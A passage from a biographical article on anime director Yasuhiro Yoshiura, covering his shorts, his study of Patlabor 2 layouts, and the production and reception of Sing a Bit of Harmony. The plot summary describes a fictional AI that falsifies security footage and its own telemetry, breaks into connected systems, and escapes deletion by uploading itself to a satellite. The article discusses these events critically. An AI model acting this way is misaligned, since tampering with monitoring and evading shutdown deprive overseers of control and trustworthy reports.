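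When an audience member in Edinburgh asked whether *Harmonie* would again bring together two fundamentally different people, Yoshiura said it didn't necessarily follow that theme and was "more bitter". Still, the synopsis in Loo's (2013) *Anime Mirai 2014's Stories, Key Visuals, Additional Staff Unveiled* begins with the idea that everyone has a little world of their own. This is close to that theme, and closer still to the private worlds in his statement on *Kikumana*. The film reached cinemas on 1 March 2014 and runs 25 minutes, according to its entry, *Harmonie*, in the Japanese film database JFDB.

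### Two shorts for the Animator Expo

Studio Khara and the media company Dwango then launched the Japan Animator Expo, a series of 35 online short films. Yoshiura wrote and directed two of them in 2015, and Studio Rikka and Trigger animated both.

*Power Plant No. 33*, the eleventh short, came out on 30 January. In it, a city gets its electricity from a gigantic sleeping monster, until a mysterious giant robot appears in the sky. *Time of Eve's Yasuhiro Yoshiura Pens Next Animator Expo Short* (Hamilton, 2015) lists Kaneko, the art director of *Patema Inverted*, as designer of the monster and the machines.

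*Bureau of Proto Society*, the 29th, followed on 28 August, with characters by Ikariya. In the far future, people live in underground shelters under complete control, and the members of a bureau watch old documentary videos and argue about what ruined the world. *Japan Animator Expo Streams Yasuhiro Yoshiura's 'Bureau of Proto Society' Short* (Hodgkins, 2015) quotes the official synopsis, which ends with the word "probably", so the bureau may not find the right answer. The setup closely resembles that of *Pale Cocoon*, where another bureau recovers the records of a lost world, and Yoshiura seems to have been making fun of his earlier film.

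### Learning from *Patlabor 2*

Yoshiura is a devoted fan of *Patlabor*, a franchise in which police officers pilot large robots. He told Full Frontal that his biggest reference when he makes anime is the way Mamoru Oshii made *Patlabor 2* (1993). In 1994 Oshii published *Methods*, a book of layouts from the film with his commentary, and Yoshiura goes through it every time he makes a movie.

For Oshii, a layout was a blueprint that every department could work from. It specified the angle of view, perspective, camera movement, brightness and even the type of lens to imitate. He wanted the film to look as if someone had shot it with a real camera.

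Animétudes' *Mobile Police Patlabor 2 The Movie* (2022) discusses several examples from the book. In one shot, a woman sits in her car at dusk. The layout artist placed the vanishing point, where the lines of perspective meet, near her armpit, which makes the sky in the car window look larger. The artist also drew her neck thicker than it should be to suit the composition.

Other choices were about meaning. Satoshi Kon, one of the layout artists, who later directed *Perfect Blue*, recalled a scene in which a policeman at home hears alarming news. Oshii asked for a sliding door behind the policeman to stay open, with darkness beyond it. Kon took this as a sign of uncertainty entering a peaceful household, as Ishijima (2016) recounts in *Depth that Incorporates even Meaningless Randomness into Its Design*.

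Animétudes traces the system's first clear form to the television series *Heidi, Girl of the Alps* (1974), whose director, Isao Takahata, took the layouts away from the animators and gave them to one specialist, Hayao Miyazaki. Oshii's *Patlabor 2* was new mainly in how much information each layout contained.

Yoshiura's 3DCG makes part of this much easier because it immediately gives him the correct perspective, which Oshii's artists had to construct by hand. He still has to decide when to thicken a neck or leave a door open, and *Methods* remains useful for those decisions. Layouts also suit a director who is used to working alone. Yoshiura made them himself on *Patema Inverted*, so he could settle the composition of a shot before anyone else started drawing it.

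He got to try this on *Patlabor* itself with *Mobile Police Patlabor Reboot* (2016), an eight-minute film from Studio Khara. When talk of a short *Patlabor* remake began, he asked to direct it and kept pressing. According to Full Frontal, the film was planned entirely in computer graphics, but Yoshiura insisted on 2D characters. He said he wanted to compete with the earlier *Patlabor* works, and used all the 3D layout techniques he had built up to try to match their artists.

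Yoshiura directed, storyboarded and was director of photography on *Mobile Police Patlabor Reboot*, and wrote the script with Kazunori Ito, one of the franchise's creators. Yutaka Izubuchi, another of the creators, designed the machines and edited the film. Pineda (2016), in *Animator Expo Site Streams 'Mobile Police Patlabor Reboot' Short Anime*, reported that the short screened for a week in Tokyo and Osaka in October and went online in November. Yoshiura had a desk at Studio Khara during the production, but he told Full Frontal that he isn't affiliated with the studio.

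He had a smaller part in Khara's next project, *The Dragon Dentist*. It grew out of the Expo's first short and became the studio's first anime for television, as Hodgkins (2016) reported in *Evangelion's Studio Turns 'Dragon Dentist' Short Into Its 1st TV Special*. NHK showed it in two parts on 18 and 25 February 2017. The heroine is a newly appointed dentist who protects her country's guardian dragon from tooth decay. Kazuya Tsurumaki directed the special, and Anime News Network credits Yoshiura as a unit director, meaning he oversaw part of the production under Tsurumaki.

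## How was Sing a Bit of Harmony made, and what has he said about AI and his work since?

Yoshiura's next feature after *Patema Inverted* was *Sing a Bit of Harmony* (2021), released eight years later. At some point before making it, he worked on another film that fell through. He told Full Frontal that the abandoned film was a young-adult story about a boy and a girl, and that he carried its idea of high school students doing their best into *Sing a Bit of Harmony*. He didn't name a studio or say why the project ended. He also didn't mention an AI in it, so he may have thought of the teenagers before the robot.

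The Japanese title, *Ai no Utagoe o Kikasete*, means "Let me hear Ai's singing voice". "Ai" could be a girl's name, the Japanese word for love, or the letters AI.

The film takes place in the near future, in a small Japanese town where a technology company called Hoshima tests its robots and AI systems. Satomi Amano, a high school student, lives with her mother Mitsuko, who develops AI for the company. Satomi's classmates shun her because of a past incident, and she has drifted apart from her childhood friend Toma. Mitsuko is about to run a secret test. An AI in a lifelike robot body will spend a few days in Satomi's class as a new student, Shion Ashimori, to see whether she can pass for human. (The surname is the same as that of Dr Ashimori in *Time of Eve*, probably as a joke for people who know the earlier film.)

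Shion recognises Satomi, asks her whether she is happy and starts singing. The review site FictionMachine points out that Shion fails the test almost immediately, and Satomi has to persuade her friends to hide the truth to save her mother's project. Over the next few days, Shion finds Satomi friends, helps them with their own troubles and brings Satomi and Toma closer again, mostly by singing. Meanwhile, someone is altering the school's security recordings and the data that Shion's body sends back to Hoshima.

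When the company finds out, it seizes Shion and every device that holds footage of her, and prepares to delete her. Satomi then learns that Shion is a modified version of an AI that Toma gave her when they were children. Satomi, her mother and her friends break into Hoshima and get Shion to the roof, where Toma connects her to the building's antenna. Shion uploads herself to a satellite and watches over Satomi from orbit.

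The childhood gift explains how Shion knew Satomi on her first day. It also shows that Shion's aim didn't come from the company, Hoshima. Nippon Connection's *Sing A Bit Of Harmony* describes her as an AI with the mission of giving Satomi new hope, but Hoshima only wanted to know whether she could pass as a student. So the film has the kind of plot Yoshiura admired in Asimov, in which a robot's odd behavior turns out to have its own logic. Shion doesn't need to become human, and she ends the film as an AI in a satellite.

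### The collaborators

J.C.Staff, a large commercial studio, animated *Sing a Bit of Harmony*. Funimation, an American anime distributor, announced the film as a co-production with J.C.Staff on 10 September 2020, more than a year before it opened. AWN, an animation news site, names Bandai Namco Arts as a third producer, and Shochiku distributed the film in Japan. The film therefore had an American company involved from the start, whereas Yoshiura's producers had needed a crowdfunding campaign to get a good disc of *Time of Eve* to foreign fans three years after that film came out.

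Yoshiura created the story and co-wrote the script with Ichiro Okouchi, the main writer of *Code Geass*. Yoshiura had written his earlier features alone. Kanna Kii drew the original character designs. Another artist then adapted them for animation, which needs figures simple enough to draw thousands of times.

Sources credit that second job differently. Some listings name Shuichi Shimamura as animation character designer and chief supervising animator, with Hidekazu Shimamura as a supervising animator under him. AWN mentions only Hidekazu, as animation director. The characters 秀一 can be read as either Shuichi or Hidekazu, so the two names may refer to one person.

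Ryo Takahashi composed the music and Yohei Matsui wrote the lyrics. Tao Tsuchiya, best known as a live-action actress, voiced Shion and did most of the singing. Haruka Fukuhara played Satomi, Asuka Kudo played Toma, and Sayaka Ohara played Satomi's mother.

### Why the songs needed a video storyboard

Anime directors usually plan a film with a drawn storyboard, a series of small pictures with notes on the action, dialogue and length of each shot. Yoshiura instead made a video storyboard, a timed film with sound, which he called a "blueprint". He told Full Frontal that he knew from the planning stage that he would need one, because the harmony between sound and picture was extremely important in a musical comedy.

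A video storyboard helps the director time cuts to a song. At 24 frames a second, each beat of a song with, say, 120 beats a minute lasts 12 frames. If a shot ends six frames late, the cut falls halfway between two beats, and the audience will probably feel that something is off even if nobody can say what. A written note that a shot lasts "about three seconds" isn't precise enough to prevent this. With a video storyboard, the director can play the song against rough pictures, see the mistake and move the cut before anyone spends weeks animating the shot.

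Yoshiura also used it for scenes without songs, because he cares a lot about the rhythm in which characters answer one another. This interest goes back to *Kikumana* and *Aquatic Language*.

The music also contains small hints about the story that viewers may only notice on a second viewing, according to Brina Palencia, who directed the songs for the English dub (Barnett, 2022, *Sing A Bit Of Harmony Interview*). A musical hint only works if the same theme returns at the right moment, which is much easier to plan when the music is already part of the storyboard.

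Yoshiura told Ishizawa that the film was "kind of a love letter to foreign musical films", though he found it a little embarrassing to say so. In most stage and screen musicals, nobody finds it strange when a character starts to sing, but in *Sing a Bit of Harmony* the other students stare at Shion in disbelief. Risa Mei, the English voice of Satomi, compared it to someone running into your room and singing at the top of their lungs. Because the singing is part of the robot's odd behavior, Yoshiura can set a musical in an otherwise realistic school.

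Palencia described song as Shion's "own language", which she uses to say what she means and to help other people understand their feelings. In one scene AWN describes, Shion sings to a quarrelling couple in a downpour until the sun breaks through. Palencia was promoting the film, so her praise doesn't count for much, but she had to work out what every line was for to translate it. She told AWN she knew she had the right English lyric when it made her cry. FictionMachine thought the Japanese songs were clearly better than the English ones.

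### Trying to delegate

Yoshiura told Full Frontal that he tried at first to leave more of the work to others this time, but ended up doing many things himself as the production went on. He said he wanted to find a way of working that would let him delegate more.

The credits suggest that he did make some progress. He is credited as creator, director, co-writer, storyboard artist and unit director, but not for the 3DCG, editing, photography or sound direction, which he also did on the web version of *Time of Eve*. However, credits don't list every correction a director makes to other people's work, and he may have spent the time on those.

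Yoshiura's video storyboard probably made delegation easier by giving a big staff clear instructions, but it also meant that he had settled the timing of the songs and conversations before most of them started work. His 3DCG layouts have a similar effect on shot composition.

### Release and prizes

The film runs 108 minutes. It had its international premiere in Glasgow on 2 October 2021 at Scotland Loves Anime, which had given *Patema Inverted* two awards, and opened in Japan on 29 October. Funimation showed it in American and Canadian cinemas on three days in late January 2022, either subtitled or dubbed in English. Releases in Australia, New Zealand, Britain and Ireland followed within the week.

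Megumu Maeda's manga version began in the Japanese magazine *Monthly Afternoon* in June 2021, before the film reached cinemas, and ran until July 2022.

Hazra (2021) reports in *Fortune Favors Lady Nikuko, Sing a Bit of Harmony Anime Films Win* that the film won the Audience Award in Scotland, while Studio 4°C's *Fortune Favors Lady Nikuko* won the Jury Award. The festival's host called the audience's choice "something of a surprise" in a post on his blog, Schoolgirl Milky Crisis' *Audience Award 2021* (2021). He had been describing the film as "Ghost in the Shell meets Glee", referring to Mamoru Oshii's film about a cyborg policewoman and an American television series about a school choir. The film also won the Best Animation Film Award at that year's New York City Film & Television Festival.

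Its most prominent honour came from the Japan Academy Film Prize, the country's main film awards. Some sources say the film won a prize there and others say it was only nominated. Both are right because, according to Siliconera, all five nominees received an award called Excellent Animation of the Year and then competed for the top prize. Mateo (2022) reported for Anime News Network that the top prize went to *Evangelion: 3.0+1.0 Thrice Upon a Time* on 11 March 2022. Yoshiura had once designed an aquarium for that film series, of which this was the last instalment.

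Full Frontal says that audiences received *Sing a Bit of Harmony* very well, especially people who work in anime, and that it has "a small cult following in Japan". This description suggests that the film may not have been a box-office hit.

### A friendly film about AI

Yoshiura made the film so cheerful because most works about AI discuss its dangers. He told Full Frontal that he could understand why some people give such warnings, but thought there were too many and wanted to do something positive instead. He added that fiction can sometimes influence reality, which he said was one of the film's messages.

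Shion gets her way partly by breaking into the connected systems around her, and nearly everything in the town is connected. The interviewer said the film presents this as neither good nor bad, and asked whether it wasn't a bit scary. Yoshiura agreed that some science fiction fans in Japan had found the story frightening.

The interviewer then suggested in his defence that the ends justify the means, because the characters use the technology for a good cause. Instead of agreeing, Yoshiura said that the characters are high school students, who accept technology and use it naturally without questioning it. The adults in the film do talk about the dangers. He said he wasn't trying to claim that everything is fine with this technology, and that there is a dilemma, which is what makes science fiction interesting.

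This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the film ignores the risks, but it's less convincing for the frightened fans, who were presumably worried by what Shion can do, whether or not an adult on screen shares their worry. The adults voice the dangers, but the plot proves the teenagers right. A company decides to delete an AI that has been pursuing its own goal, and a group of students helps it escape to a satellite. The same events could open a disaster film. They lead to a happy ending here because Shion's goal is kind and she has pursued it faithfully for years. Viewers know this by the end, but Hoshima's staff have much less reason to believe it when they find out what she has been doing.

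His remark about fiction influencing reality has a similar weakness. If films can shape how people treat AI, the warnings he is tired of may be useful too. But he said only that there were too many warnings, not that they were wrong, and one hopeful film among many frightening ones does little to make people careless.

### From niche subject to daily news

Yoshiura thinks the audience changed more than he did. He told Full Frontal that when he made *Time of Eve*, the average person wouldn't have understood AI as a topic, and only people interested in science fiction cared about it. While making *Sing a Bit of Harmony*, he realised that everyone now knew what AI was.

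He had noticed a similar change in attitudes to work. Some characters in *Time of Eve* are afraid that robots will take people's jobs, and in February 2022 Ishizawa asked Yoshiura whether he had seen such a future coming. Yoshiura didn't claim to have predicted anything. He said the film used classic themes, and that few people at the time believed AI would take over anyone's job. He found it interesting that, ten years later, people saw the film as a kind of social commentary. Ishizawa also mentioned growing concern about AI songwriting, but Yoshiura gave no opinion on it.

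He described *Time of Eve* to Ishizawa as a fictional story that grew out of his personal interests, and *Sing a Bit of Harmony* as "something nearly realistic". The second description fits the town, whose automated buses and farm machines are hardly science fiction any more, better than it fits Shion, a robot who can pass for a teenager.

Even so, the film's advertising never called it science fiction. Yoshiura told Full Frontal that the genre's elements had spread widely and could now reach everyone, but that insisting on the label would still turn some people away. He isn't a great fan of "hard" science fiction, which puts scientific accuracy first, and he described his own stories as accessible and classic.

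Public opinion has moved again since then. A FictionMachine review from March 2026 begins by associating AI today with a technology bubble, runaway investment, and large language models that use up energy and fresh water. The reviewer writes that the idea seemed "much more cosy and entertaining" five years earlier, and places *Sing a Bit of Harmony* in a "more innocent past". The Japanese fans had been afraid of what an AI might do by itself, while the reviewer worries about the companies that build it and what they consume. The film does include a powerful technology company, but the company's main offence is wanting to delete Shion.

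The reviewer still liked the film very much, and thought it got better as it went along. The review compares it to Steven Spielberg's *E.T. the Extra-Terrestrial* (1982), and the comparison works well for the plot, since in both films children hide a strange visitor from the authorities and help it escape into the sky. It may also explain why the film has aged better than its subject. Viewers don't need to feel hopeful about the AI industry to want Shion to get away, any more than they need a view on space travel to enjoy *E.T.*

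### Since 2021

After the release, much of Yoshiura's public activity was showing and discussing films he had already made. In February 2022, the Japan Foundation streamed *Patema Inverted* and the film version of *Time of Eve* free for two weeks in an online festival across 25 countries. Nippon Connection screened *Sing a Bit of Harmony* in Germany that year, and Yoshiura presented it in France at the Carrefour du cinéma d'animation, where Full Frontal interviewed him.

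In that interview, published in April 2023, Yoshiura also discussed *Patlabor EZY*, a new entry in his favourite franchise. Yutaka Izubuchi, who had worked with him on *Patlabor Reboot*, was due to direct it and had asked him several times to take part. Yoshiura said the timing hadn't matched and he had no plans to join for now, but he would definitely accept another chance to work on *Patlabor*.

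In May 2026 he gave an interview to the Polish pop-culture site Popkulturowy Kociołek. According to an English summary, he said he aims to make "user-friendly" science fiction that puts entertainment and universal emotions ahead of moralising and sets its fantastic elements in everyday places. He also said his interest in how technology fits into daily life helps him keep these stories realistic.

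He also defended his "indie-style" way of working, arguing that doing so many jobs himself keeps his original vision intact. This sounds different from his earlier wish to delegate more, but he may believe both that the films are better when he controls them closely and that making them this way is exhausting.

A filmography updated after the Polish interview lists *Sing a Bit of Harmony* as his most recent work as director. He could still have a film in development, since studios often announce projects late and he has already had one cancelled before the public heard of it.
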